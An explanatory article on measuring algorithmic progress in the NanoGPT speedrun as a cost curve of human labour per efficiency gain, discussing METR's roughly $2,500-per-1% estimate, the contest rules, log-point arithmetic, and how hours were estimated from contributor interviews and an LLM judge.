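# Estimating algorithmic progress from the human effort behind machine-learning leaderboards

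## The NanoGPT speedrun and the idea of a cost curve

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation, time or money. Most of the data on it come from published papers, as Hans Gundlach notes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Another source is public contests to train a given kind of model faster, whose organisers keep the code of every winning entry. If the human labour behind each entry can also be estimated, we can calculate how many hours of work, or dollars of wages, a further gain in efficiency takes. In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published such an estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in the least time. It estimated very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement.

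### Training, loss and time

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training starts with random parameters and repeats one step thousands of times. Each step compares the model's predictions for a batch of text with the actual next tokens, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The rule for computing this adjustment is called the optimizer.

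Loss measures how poor a model's predictions are, so lower is better. The speedrun uses cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over text held out from training. The target on the main track is 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27, for the correct token. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's home page, precisely defines the goal as a model that assigns a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the held-out text.

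The training needed to reach a given loss can be measured in wall-clock time, which is the time that elapses during training, or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training computation. A program that keeps the chips busier, or calculates with less precise numbers, finishes sooner without doing fewer operations. Wall-clock time also depends on the hardware. According to BlinkDL, in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, an offshoot of the contest's code, the run that became the speedrun's starting point took 90 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips and 45 minutes on eight of the newer H100s. The time halved because of the hardware, not better training methods, so a contest meant to reveal algorithmic progress needs the same hardware for everyone.

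### Effort in place of years

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually take the form of a yearly rate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who wrote the speedrun's baseline, gave a typical one in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train its GPT-2 model in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat that model's score on a standard set of tests for about $73. That is a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Calendar time is convenient to use because every paper and record has a date, but hardly any report the hours of work behind them.

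The trouble is that a yearly rate is a product of two things:

gain per year = (gain per hour of research) × (hours of research per year)

Suppose that a field doubles its workforce every year, and that each further 1% of efficiency takes twice as many hours as it did the year before. The yearly rate of progress then stays constant even though improvements are rapidly getting harder to find. If hiring stops, progress slows, and no one could have predicted the slowdown from the earlier yearly figures alone.

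Parts of the speedrun's own history are hard to interpret for this reason. The late-2025 edition of *Modded-NanoGPT* lists no records between 6 June and 4 October 2024. Ten records follow in less than seven weeks, and the best time drops from 31.4 minutes to 5.03. Another gap runs from late January to late May 2025, and then fourteen records were set between 23 August and 24 October. The dates alone don't show whether ideas ran out in the spring of 2025 and new ones turned up in August, or whether people were busy with other things.

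A cost curve plots performance against the cumulative hours or money that people have spent to reach it, rather than against dates, so a month in which nobody works takes up no room on the horizontal axis. Its slope is an estimate of how hard the next improvement is, and one can combine that slope with any assumption about future staffing. The curve also puts human researchers and AI systems on a common scale, since both cost money. However, someone has to reconstruct the hours after the fact.

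### The contest

Keller Jordan founded the speedrun in 2024. Participants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, in the shortest wall-clock time on eight H100s. The target and the starting time come from Karpathy's llm.c project, in which he and other contributors replicated the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The replication run, dated 28 May 2024, reached the target after 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens, and counts as record 1.

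Speedrun entrants may not alter the stream of training or validation text, though they may choose how to divide it into batches and sequences. They must show that the model reaches the target. Since early 2025 they also may not use certain extra compiler settings, which save a few seconds of training but can extend the untimed preparation of the code beyond half an hour. They may change everything else, including the model's architecture, the optimizer, the numerical precision and the low-level code that runs on the chips. The February 2025 rules omit an early cap of 124 million active parameters per token, although Gundlach still describes main-track models as keeping to it with minor variation.

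In January 2025, one run reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official time that month, by switching to a better tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Jordan called the result very interesting but kept it off the official list because a new tokenizer changes the tokens that the model has to predict.

To claim a record, an entrant opens a pull request, a public proposal to change the code in the contest's repository, with the new script and the logs of its runs. Because the final loss varies slightly between runs of the same script, the logs must show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the mean loss is 3.28 or below. Jordan waives this test for entries that only make the code run faster without changing the learning itself. The waiver has once let through entries that missed the target. A contributor later found that records 23 and 24 average 3.281, and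 records 22 and 25 probably do too. Jordan attributed the excess to a change he had made while re-timing an older record, and let all four records stand.

Times also vary a little from machine to machine, so entrants rerun the standing record alongside their own version, and only the difference counts. In one example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but it took 86.74 seconds when the entrant reran it. The new version took 86.22 seconds on the same machine. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second gain and subtracted it from the official time, for a new record of 85.58 seconds.

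In an earlier analysis, METR counted 77 records submitted by 36 people by March 2026. In April 2026 the count reached 82, the record time was under 2 minutes, and the total speedup was about 33 times.

| Record | Date | Time (minutes) | Main change | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | llm.c baseline | 1 |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 1.4 |
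| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer | 1.8 |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | Longer context with a new attention library | 8.9 |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.992 | Several changes to attention and optimizer | 15 |
| 41 | October 2025 | 2.345 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 19 |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 | | 31 |

One of the two other tracks, the medium track, has a target of 2.92 and starts from Karpathy's 350-million-parameter baseline, which took 5.8 hours. Its second record, in January 2025, took 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold gain, because Jordan scaled up the recipe already developed on the main track. Six more records by April 2025 brought the time to 24.5 minutes, a further gain of a factor of 1.2. A cost curve for the medium track alone would mean very little, because most of the work behind the 12-fold gain took place on the main track.

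Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the optimizer track, which fixes the model, the data and the architecture. Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target, with no limit on time. An optimizer that needs fewer steps can therefore set a record without reducing training time, because each step may be slower.

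### Muon, or what a record contains

Record 3, of 4 October 2024, introduced an optimizer called Muon and cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, and an optimizer computes an update matrix for each one at every step. An update matrix G can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the strength of the update along each. Muon averages recent gradients into G, as older optimizers do, and then replaces G with approximately UVᵀ. This gives all the directions nearly the same strength, so a few large ones no longer dominate the update.

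Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon approximates the result by rescaling G, calling it X, and repeating one cheap operation five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Jordan reported that, on this task, models trained with Muon learned about 1.5 times as much from each token as those trained with Adam, the standard optimizer, with less than 2% extra time.

The row for record 3 has a date, a time, a one-line description and two names, but no training log. Part of the gain from Muon came in later records. Record 4 improved the optimizer and brought the time to 22.3 minutes, and record 6 spread the optimizer's extra work across the eight chips. Some of the effort also came before the speedrun. Jordan found several of Muon's design choices while competing in a similar contest for image recognition, and the key approximation came from a draft paper that Jeremy Bernstein,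 one of its two authors, had sent him. An hour count for record 3 depends heavily on whether it includes that earlier work.

Muon is also the main reason to think that a contest on such a small model is relevant to large ones. varunneal, who set record 38 by refining Muon, traces Muon's adoption in the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) adds GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash to the list, but finds in small experiments that Muon makes fast early progress and then slows. Muon is unusual among the records, though. Record 7 came from upgrading to a newer version of the PyTorch library, and record 18 came from lowering one constant from 30 to 15.

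### Which leaderboards can support a cost curve

METR lists the properties that an optimisation problem should have for this purpose, and four of them are needed before the calculation can begin. The metric must be single and fixed, because a contest that trades speed against accuracy has no single gain to plot. The history must be documented. Progress should be fairly regular, because if a field goes months without progress between breakthroughs, the slope depends on whether the latest one falls within the period measured. Checking a result must require few resources, or few people will take part and errors will go uncorrected.

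The speedrun does well on all four. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, reran the early records on their own cluster and reproduced the times almost exactly, which they could do only because each record had a complete script. Progress was uneven in 2024, when record 12 cut the time by 30%, but after January 2025 no record cut it by more than 8%. A run takes minutes, though entrants have to average many runs because the results are noisy.

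The leaderboard doesn't record the hours people worked or the experiments that failed. In May 2026, three Yale students proposed an entry that cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. djdumpling (2026) recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR* that they had first tried dozens of experiments that did not work.

Other public contests share parts of the format. The closest is described in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, where entrants train a model for spreadsheet-like data to a fixed score on a single chip. The best time has fallen from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. A cost curve for this contest seems feasible, but it would concern a different kind of model. Q Labs runs Slowrun, which lists records with contributors' names and ranks entries by the lowest loss reached within a fixed budget of time or computation. Converting a lower loss into a percentage of time saved would require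 a separate model of how loss falls with computation, and any errors in that model would affect the result.

The industry benchmark MLPerf Training times runs to a fixed quality, but entrants choose their own hardware. The winning times that NVIDIA reported in June 2026 came from clusters of 64 to 8,192 chips, so a faster time may reflect a bigger cluster rather than a better method. Karpathy's nanochat project, the source of his $73 figure, also measures how long training takes to reach a fixed score, using eight H100s. Many of its improvements originated in the speedrun, so it shares the medium track's problem that many of the hours behind its gains were spent elsewhere.

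### The calculation in outline

Efficiency, written A, is the starting time divided by the current time, so halving the time doubles A. For each record, one computes the rise in A over the previous record and estimates the hours people spent on the entry, either by asking them or by judging from the code. The cost curve plots the logarithm of A against the running total of hours. On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal percentage gains, so the slope is the percentage gained per hour. Dividing an hourly wage by the slope gives the cost of a 1% gain.

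A straight line on such a plot would mean that each further 1% improvement takes as much human labour as the last, and a line that flattens would mean that each takes more. Either shape supports a forecast of how much labour the next halving of training time should take. The much faster times reported in autumn 2026 provide a test of that forecast.

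## Turning a table of records into a measure of efficiency

The leaderboard lists times, but the vertical axis of a cost curve needs a unit that makes early and late gains comparable. Seconds saved are a poor choice because the runs became much shorter. Record 2 saved 13.6 minutes, while the Yale students' entry of May 2026 saved 0.6 seconds, when the whole run lasted only 81.8 seconds.

Measuring progress by the rise in efficiency, A, has the opposite problem, because it overstates later improvements. Record 2 saved 30% of the original training time, which raised A by 0.43, from 1 to 1.43. The students' entry saved only 0.6 seconds out of 81.8, which raised A by 0.25, from 33.0 to 33.25. By this measure, the students' improvement looks more than half as large as Record 2's.

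Logarithms remove both distortions because gains in efficiency multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, two changes that make training 1.4 and 1.1 times as fast together make it 1.54 times as fast. A log point is a change of 0.01 in ln A, the natural logarithm of efficiency. Record 2 raised efficiency by 36 log points, and the students' entry raised it by 0.7.

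| Change | Cut in time | A multiplied by | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 entry (81.8 to 81.2 s) | 0.7% | 1.007 | 0.7 |
| Record 3, Muon (31.4 to 24.9 min) | 21% | 1.26 | 23 |
| Record 12 (7.2 to 5.03 min) | 30% | 1.43 | 36 |
| Any halving | 50% | 2 | 69 |
| Record 19 to April 2026 | 57% | 2.33 | 84 |
| Record 1 to record 77 | 97% | 31 | 345 |

Taking the logarithm also keeps the choice of starting time from affecting the curve's slope. Since ln A is the logarithm of the starting time minus that of the current time, a baseline of 60 minutes instead of 45 would raise every point on the curve by the same 29 log points.

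For small changes, a percentage cut and a log point are nearly the same. A 1% cut, for example, is 1.005 log points. They diverge for larger changes. METR reports that training time fell by 57% between record 19, in January 2025, and April 2026. That is equivalent to a 133% rise in A, because 1/0.43 is 2.33, or 84 log points, because −ln 0.43 is 0.84. By METR's figures, the labour over this period cost about $200,000. The cost per 1% is therefore about $3,500 using the 57% cut, $1,500 using the 133% rise, or $2,400 using the 84 log points.

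METR's headline figure of $2,500 is best read as the price of a log point, or of a 1% cut in whatever the training time currently is, because only log points give a result close to it. METR's wording is ambiguous, since the same note refers to both a "1 percentage-point optimization" and a semi-elasticity, an economist's term for a relation involving a logarithm. If $2,500 instead always bought one percentage point of record 19's time, another $107,500 would bring training time to zero, which is impossible. In log points, the same money would bring it from 81 seconds to about 53.

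### How precisely the contest measures a gain

Late records typically save less time than the difference in run time between two servers, so the contest counts only the gain over a rerun of the old record on the same machine. In METR's example, the old record ran 0.64 seconds slower on the entrant's machine than its official time. The new version saved 0.52 seconds over that rerun, so comparing its raw time with the official record would have shown a slowdown.

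The gap between machines can be much wider. djdumpling reports that the standing record took 85.9 seconds on a rented H100 server, compared with an official time of about 81.8. The students' change saved 0.685 seconds (0.80%) on that server and 0.554 seconds out of 80.4 (0.69%) on a server with H200 chips, a later version of the H100. Because the rule subtracts seconds rather than percentages, a gain measured on a slow machine is slightly overstated when the maintainer applies it to a faster official time, though the error is trivial for any one record.

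Run-to-run noise adds to this. The students ran the old and new versions ten times each on the H200 server, and the spread of those times implies a standard error of about 0.07 seconds on the difference, or 13% of the gain. If the roughly sixty records since record 19 all had independent errors of this size, the total error would be about 0.6 seconds, against some 107 seconds saved. Timing noise therefore has little effect on the slope of a cost curve over many records, but it makes the size of any single late record imprecise. The errors would not cancel in this way if people mostly submitted entries that happened to get favorable timings, which is a reason for the maintainer to check them.

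The rules have changed once in a way that affects the calculation. Record 21 is listed at 2.933 minutes and record 22 at 2.990, so the newer record appears slower. Between the two, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest stopped giving entrants ten untimed training steps, which added 0.85 seconds, and banned extra compiler settings, which added about 3 seconds. A later version of PyTorch added another second. Record 21 took 3.014 minutes when re-timed under these conditions, and this is the figure to compare with record 22. Dividing the first listed time by the last understates the improvement by 2.7 log points, so the gain since record 19 is about 87 log points rather than 84.

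Loss is another source of slack, because an entry must reach 3.28 but gets no credit for going lower. The students found that shortening the old record from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410, with no other change, saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss by 0.00375, enough to miss the target. At that rate, 0.001 of loss corresponds to about 0.44 seconds. Their own entry was 0.554 seconds faster than the old record and its loss was 0.00076 lower, so at equal loss it would have been about 0.9 seconds faster. Entrants need some margin to pass the statistical test, but the next entrant can use any excess to shorten the schedule without a new idea.

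### Fewer operations or faster execution

Training time is the number of operations divided by the number performed per second. In logarithms the two parts simply add:

gain in ln A = gain from fewer operations + gain from faster execution

An optimizer that needs fewer training steps reduces the number of operations, and code that keeps the chips busier gets through those operations faster. Most research on algorithmic progress counts only operations, so it matters how much of the speedrun's gain comes from faster execution, which such a count would miss.

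A rough check needs only the number of tokens. The November 2024 edition of the contest's page, which BlinkDL preserves, lists 1.7 billion tokens and 7.8 minutes, compared with 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes for the baseline. Tokens had fallen by a factor of 5.9 and time by 5.8, so the computer was processing tokens at almost exactly its original speed. By October 2025 the run used 0.73 billion tokens and took 2.345 minutes. Tokens had fallen by a factor of 13.7 and time by 19 since the baseline, so each token took about 30% less time. Some of this reduction came from doing less work per token, because entrants had removed layers and limited how far back most of the model's attention reached.

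In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate the training tokens and FLOPs of the record-holding runs, then compared the fall in FLOPs with the fall in time. The two curves nearly coincide. From 2024 to 2026, everything other than fewer FLOPs contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the reduction in time, or under 10 log points out of roughly 345. The gap is larger on the medium track, where the comparison has to start from a later record because the baseline run lacks the necessary information.

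The factor of 1.1 almost certainly doesn't reflect all the gains from faster execution. Record 7, which upgraded PyTorch, cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0, and record 10, which stored intermediate results in a less precise number format, cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Neither change, as described, removes any operations, and together they give a speedup of 1.15. So either other changes made the chips less busy and cancelled part of this gain, or the FLOP estimates are off by a few percent. Either way, the factor is a net figure, so it can be small even if a lot of engineering went into faster execution.

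Larry Dial, who set many of the records of autumn 2025, gives a more detailed account in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. He lists sixteen changes with a rough estimate of the seconds each one saved. He classes ten as machine learning, which together saved 19 seconds, and six as engineering, which saved 9. Engineering therefore accounts for about a third of the recent gain, far above its share in Gundlach's total. The two divisions do not quite match, however. Dial's engineering changes include a routine for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which halves the operations because the result is symmetric, while his machine-learning changes include a wider use of low-precision numbers, which does not change the operation count.

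Gundlach warns against applying the 1.1 to other periods, because the 2024 baseline already ran on highly optimised software, which may have left little room for faster execution. To estimate the earlier gains, he compares the roughly $50,000 it cost to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 Karpathy spent on a replication in 2024. Dividing the 2019 cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations leaves about $1,670, or 2.5 times what Karpathy paid. Gundlach puts this remaining factor at about 2.25, between the results for $50,000 and for a lower cost estimate of $43,000. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that OpenAI passed over its data ten times. With twenty passes it falls below 1, which would mean that software had become slower.

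Such comparisons also cannot detect some kinds of engineering. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it takes a lot of work just to keep chips busy as they become faster and companies link more of them together. A company that succeeds uses the same fraction of its chips' capacity as the year before, so it shows no measured progress. The speedrun has always used the same eight chips, so its entrants have not had to do this work.

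Wall-clock time is still the better axis for plotting this contest's progress against human effort, because the entrants were trying to reduce it. If progress were measured in operations instead, the hours people spent making code faster would appear as effort without any gain.

### Imported, adapted and invented gains

A log point gained from a new idea and one gained from installing a library count the same on the vertical axis. In April 2026, METR tried to separate them by sorting the 77 records then on the leaderboard in two ways, with help from the coding agent Claude Code. One way was by origin. METR classed a record as "imported" if it applied a known technique directly, "adapted" if it changed a known technique significantly, and "invented" if the core idea arose in the speedrun.

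| Origin | Example | Speedup | Log points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | FlashAttention 3, a fast attention library (record 29) | 6.7 | 190 | 55% |
| Adapted | Skip connections from an image-model design (record 11) | 3.0 | 110 | 32% |
| Invented | Muon (record 3), Paired Head Attention (record 58) | 1.6 | 47 | 14% |

METR's factors multiply to 32, which agrees with its total of 31 (allowing for rounding), so the shares in the table come from the factors' logarithms. METR writes that imported ideas drove 6.7 times "of the 31x total", which makes the factors sound like parts of a sum, but they add up to only 11.3.

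METR's grading of changes by depth needs the same care, because the gains multiply. A shallow change, such as a new library version or a tuned setting, is one anyone could make, while a moderate one takes some expertise. A deep change is a novel idea or an unobvious borrowing from another field, and a breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21 in the total improvement of 31 times, which leaves a factor of 31/21, or about 1.5, for deeper ideas. Shallow and moderate changes therefore make up 88% of the total in log points, rather than two-thirds. Muon, METR's example of a breakthrough, accounts for a factor of 1.26 within the remaining 1.5, so all the other deep ideas together contribute a factor of about 1.2.

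The imported share is large mostly because the contest's baseline replicated a model from 2019, and by 2024 researchers had published many improvements on that design. When record 2 adopted rotary embeddings, a known way of encoding the positions of tokens, efficiency on the leaderboard rose sharply, but nobody had learned a better way to train language models. Such a record measures how far the baseline lagged behind existing knowledge. The horizontal axis includes the hours the entrant spent finding the technique and fitting it in, but not the earlier work of discovering it. METR estimates that invented changes took about eight times as much labour per 1% gain in efficiency as imported ones.

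*modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, a 2025 project by flukeskywalker, offers a way to estimate how much of the curve is catching up to standard practice. It rearranged the contest's changes to build a plain baseline from parts that flukeskywalker considers standard for the time, leaving out the exotic ones. With the ordinary Adam optimizer, this baseline reached the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds. That is 4.4 times as fast as the 45-minute run, a gain of 148 log points, or about 43% of the speedrun's total gain by March 2026.

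The same project replaced Adam with Muon and reached the target in 6 minutes 7 seconds, a speedup by a factor of 1.68, whereas the factor for Muon in record 3 is 1.26. Most of the discrepancy arises because part of Muon's gain came only with records 4 and 6, which together with record 3 give a factor of 1.63. The two baselines also differ in more than architecture, so the comparison doesn't establish that Muon helps a modern architecture more than an old one.

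METR counts only one invention among the first 20 records, so it must have classified those two follow-ups as something else. Counting them as inventions would raise the invented factor from 1.6 to about 2.1. Giving each record a single label is imprecise when one idea takes several records to produce its full gain, or when one record, such as record 20, combines half a dozen changes. The grade of breakthrough also depends on later adoption, so a record from last month can hardly qualify.

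The records after the first 20 are more original than the early ones. METR classes a third of them, or about 19, as invented. Dividing the invented total of 1.6 by Muon's 1.26 leaves a factor of 1.27 for these, which is about 1.3 log points each. That is also the average for all later records, so inventions supplied roughly a third of the later gain. In a later note, METR treats the contributions since record 19 as mostly original and cites the April analysis in support. This is inconsistent with METR's own labels, under which most of the later records still import or adapt something. The later part of the curve is a mixture of discovery and catching up, with much less catching up than before.

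### What the target and the fixed conditions exclude

The analysis so far takes the target loss of 3.28 as given, but two years of work toward a single target will produce some gains that hold only at that target. Review screens out the crudest of these. When METR showed the maintainer changes that AI agents had found, he said he would reject one that stopped training as soon as a check reached the target, and another that froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. He was willing to accept a good deal of tuning to the settings, though he called it "less useful for helping out on other models."

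djdumpling describes how far this tuning has gone. The last 200 steps almost entirely determine whether a run passes, and earlier entrants had adjusted the settings for those steps by hand, so every alternative schedule that the students tried came out level or worse. Several newer optimizers failed for a related reason. They keep slow-moving averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole run is shorter than that. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps. Its failure on the speedrun says little about its value in a long run.

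There is one early test of whether the gains hold elsewhere. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the then-current recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, this cost $233, against $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a factor of 2.5. The main track had by then gained a factor of about 3.4 to 3.8. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model twelve times the size and a different measure of quality, but the test predates the finer adjustments of 2025 and 2026. Jordan agrees that some methods are unlikely to work at scale, such as the cap on the model's output scores that was tightened in record 18.

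Because the speedrun fixes the data, it excludes progress from better data. Gundlach estimates that the smallest GPT-2 can now reach its original HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the tokens, thanks to better text and less wasteful repetition of it. Counting this would raise the speedrun's total gain from about 30-fold to about 300-fold. He considers the figure hard to interpret, partly because the newer text may resemble the test more closely, and he suspects that text quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4. Fixing the hardware likewise excludes the tenfold fall in the price of computation that forms part of Karpathy's 600-fold saving. The timing also excludes compiling the code, which takes around seven minutes on a first run, several times as long as the training that follows.

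These conditions also influence which methods people try. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, the home page of Q Labs' contest, describes the opposite conditions, with 100 million training tokens and no limit on time or computation. That makes it worth trying large models with heavy regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising the data), computation-heavy optimizers and evolutionary search. On the speedrun, where fresh text is in effect unlimited and the shortest training time wins, most of these methods would take too long to show any benefit. The speedrun's curve therefore measures the effort needed to improve efficiency only for methods that help within a couple of minutes on eight chips.

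## Estimating the human hours behind each record

To estimate the hours for its July 2026 cost curve, METR asked two contributors how long six of their records had taken. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' figures. The scaled estimates total about 1,650 hours of work between May 2024 and April 2026.

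Researchers who study open-source software have long faced the same problem, because a repository shows when someone submitted a change but not how long it took to make. For *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software*, Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues (2022) surveyed developers on six large projects. They used more than 1,000 replies to determine how many submitted changes in six months identify a full-time contributor, then estimated each project's total effort from that threshold. METR likewise combined an easily collected trace of activity with people's own reports, but it had reports from only two people.

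### Six records from memory

The two people had set about 25 records between them, roughly 30% of the leaderboard. METR picked six of these to represent different kinds of optimisation and asked for a best estimate and a range of the hours behind each.

| Record | Main work | Cut in time | Hours (range) | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Studying the model's behaviour on validation text | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
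| 38 | Porting a method from a paper | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | One-line change from a paper, then tuning | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | New schedule for the batch size | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | Reworking an old idea | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
| 58 | Paired Head Attention | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| Total | | 9.8% | 142 | 14.5 |

The six records took an average of 24 hours each, or 14.5 hours for each 1% cut in training time. Record 38 took about fourteen times as long per 1% as record 43, so a different six could easily have given a different average. The six also brought larger gains than usual, about 1.65 log points each, compared with 1.3 for all records since record 19. If an ordinary record also takes 24 hours, the average is closer to 18 hours per 1%.

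Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 of his 25 hours exploring before he had a hypothesis worth testing, then needed three to five hours of tuning. For record 58, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days of a Christmas break and found one that worked. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Larry Dial recommends testing any plausible idea quickly because, in his experience, a good idea tends to come after about twenty bad ones.

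Hours are hard to assign to individual records. The 40 hours for record 46 include reading nearly every relevant paper on Muon for a blog post about critical batch size (roughly, the point beyond which larger batches stop being worthwhile). The contributor wanted to write the post anyway, so counting all of this reading probably overstates the effort behind the record.

Asking about hours per record causes a larger error in the other direction, because it misses work that never led to a record. One of the two contributors, who has eight records, said he tried something on most days from September or October until December. He also said that a record often took him about a day. At that rate, his eight records account for only about eight days, so much of his work seems to have led to no record.

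Both contributors had unusually long experience of the contest, so their hours might underestimate a typical entrant's. But neither thought experience had reduced the time it took to find an improvement. Their tools and intuition had improved while fewer ideas remained, and they felt these effects roughly cancelled out.

### The LLM judge

METR used a language model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, as a judge to estimate how many hours each of the remaining records on the leaderboard took. For each record, the model received the code changes, the submitter's description, the pull request discussion and the timing logs. It also received the date, the size of the gain and METR's classification of how novel the idea was.

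METR asked how long a single experienced machine-learning engineer would need to develop the change from scratch, starting from the previous record's code. The judge had to estimate three components and add them up:

- research, which covers reading, understanding the code and finding the central idea
- implementation, which covers writing the code and fitting it into the existing program
- experimentation, which covers tuning, debugging and failed attempts

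Time spent waiting for training runs did not count.

Much of the prompt warns against hindsight. The finished code shows only what worked, and a five-line change may have taken weeks of failed experiments. METR therefore told the judge to allow for dead ends even where the discussion mentions none, and to assume more of them for inventions than for imports. It added that later records involve more complicated code, which takes longer to understand and change safely.

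The prompt also gives examples to set the scale. Changing a single number should take about half an hour, and adding a known technique with a simple implementation should take about four hours. A method from a recent paper, or a new schedule that needs several rounds of tuning, should take about ten hours. Custom low-level chip code or a new optimizer variant should take about twenty hours, and an invention that could become a paper should take 35 hours or more.

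The judge's estimates averaged 13 hours per record, with a typical spread of 8 hours either way. This average depends heavily on METR's examples. If METR had doubled the hours in each example, the estimates would probably have roughly doubled too. The examples look low compared with the interviews. Record 46 was a new schedule that needed tuning, so it closely matches the ten-hour example. The judge put it at about 7 hours, and the contributor put it at 40.

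METR tested the judge's consistency by having it estimate the hours behind each record in two ways. First, the judge estimated the hours from the whole difference between the record's code and its predecessor's. Then it estimated the hours for each commit (a saved step in the code's development) separately, and METR added the results. The two sets of estimates were correlated at r = 0.88, and METR used their geometric mean.

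The high correlation shows that the judge gives similar estimates when the same work is presented in a different form. It is little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a model that underestimates the work behind small patches will do so both times. Only the comparison with the six records covered by interviews tests accuracy directly, and METR describes the relationship there as weak.

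LLM judges have done better on other data. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a judge estimated how long software tasks would take a person without AI. Its answers were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of 34 human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But that judge had an easier job because it read transcripts of the work itself, including some failed subtasks, whereas the speedrun judge is usually given only what succeeded. The human figures were also estimates rather than logged hours.

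Anthropic ran a harder test, comparing Claude's time estimates for software tasks with the time developers had recorded. The tasks came from tickets in JIRA, a work-tracking program. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* calls the accuracy promising, but METR quotes a logarithmic correlation of only 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude, compared with 0.67 for people. According to AI Native Landscape's summary, the correlations are closer when only the ranking of tasks is compared (0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for developers). Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

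If the speedrun judge has the same tendency, that would explain its error on record 46. Multiplying every estimate by the same number would then not fix the problem. It could correct the total, but the estimated hours would still be too high for easy records and too low for hard ones.

### From 13 hours to $250,000

METR nevertheless corrected the judge's estimates in this way. The contributors reported 142 hours for the six records and the judge estimated about 90, which gives a correction factor of 142/90, or 1.58. METR then multiplied the whole cumulative total by this factor.

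One can roughly reproduce METR's total from these averages. Since record 1 is the baseline, the 82 records up to April 2026 contain 81 improvements:

81 × 13 hours × 1.58 ≈ 1,660 hours

This is close to METR's figure of 1,650 hours. At $150 an hour, those hours would cost $247,500, which METR rounds to $250,000. The wage equals $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, which METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. The total is an estimate of what it would cost to hire people for the work, since much of it was done as a hobby. Dial, for instance, does not work in AI and did his experiments in his free time.

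The correction factor is the least certain number in the calculation. METR estimated its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws six records at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and recalculates the factor each time. The middle 95% of results ran from 1.07 to 2.62, so the total could be from about 1,100 to 2,700 hours. Record 46 has a particularly large influence. The factor falls to 1.23 without it, because the contributors' total is then 102 hours and the judge's is about 83.

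Even this wide interval covers only the sampling error from METR asking about some records and not others. It does not cover errors in the two contributors' memories, or differences between them and the other 36. Asking everyone on the leaderboard the same questions would take a modest amount of work and improve the estimate more than any refinement of the judge's prompt.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the interviews and the judge both gave roughly 16 hours per 1%. The two figures agree largely because METR used the interviews to adjust the judge's figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates. Before the correction, the judge's figure was 10 hours, which becomes 16 when multiplied by 1.58, and the interviews gave 14 to 15. The uncorrected figures differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is still fairly close for such rough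 methods.

### Background thinking and learning

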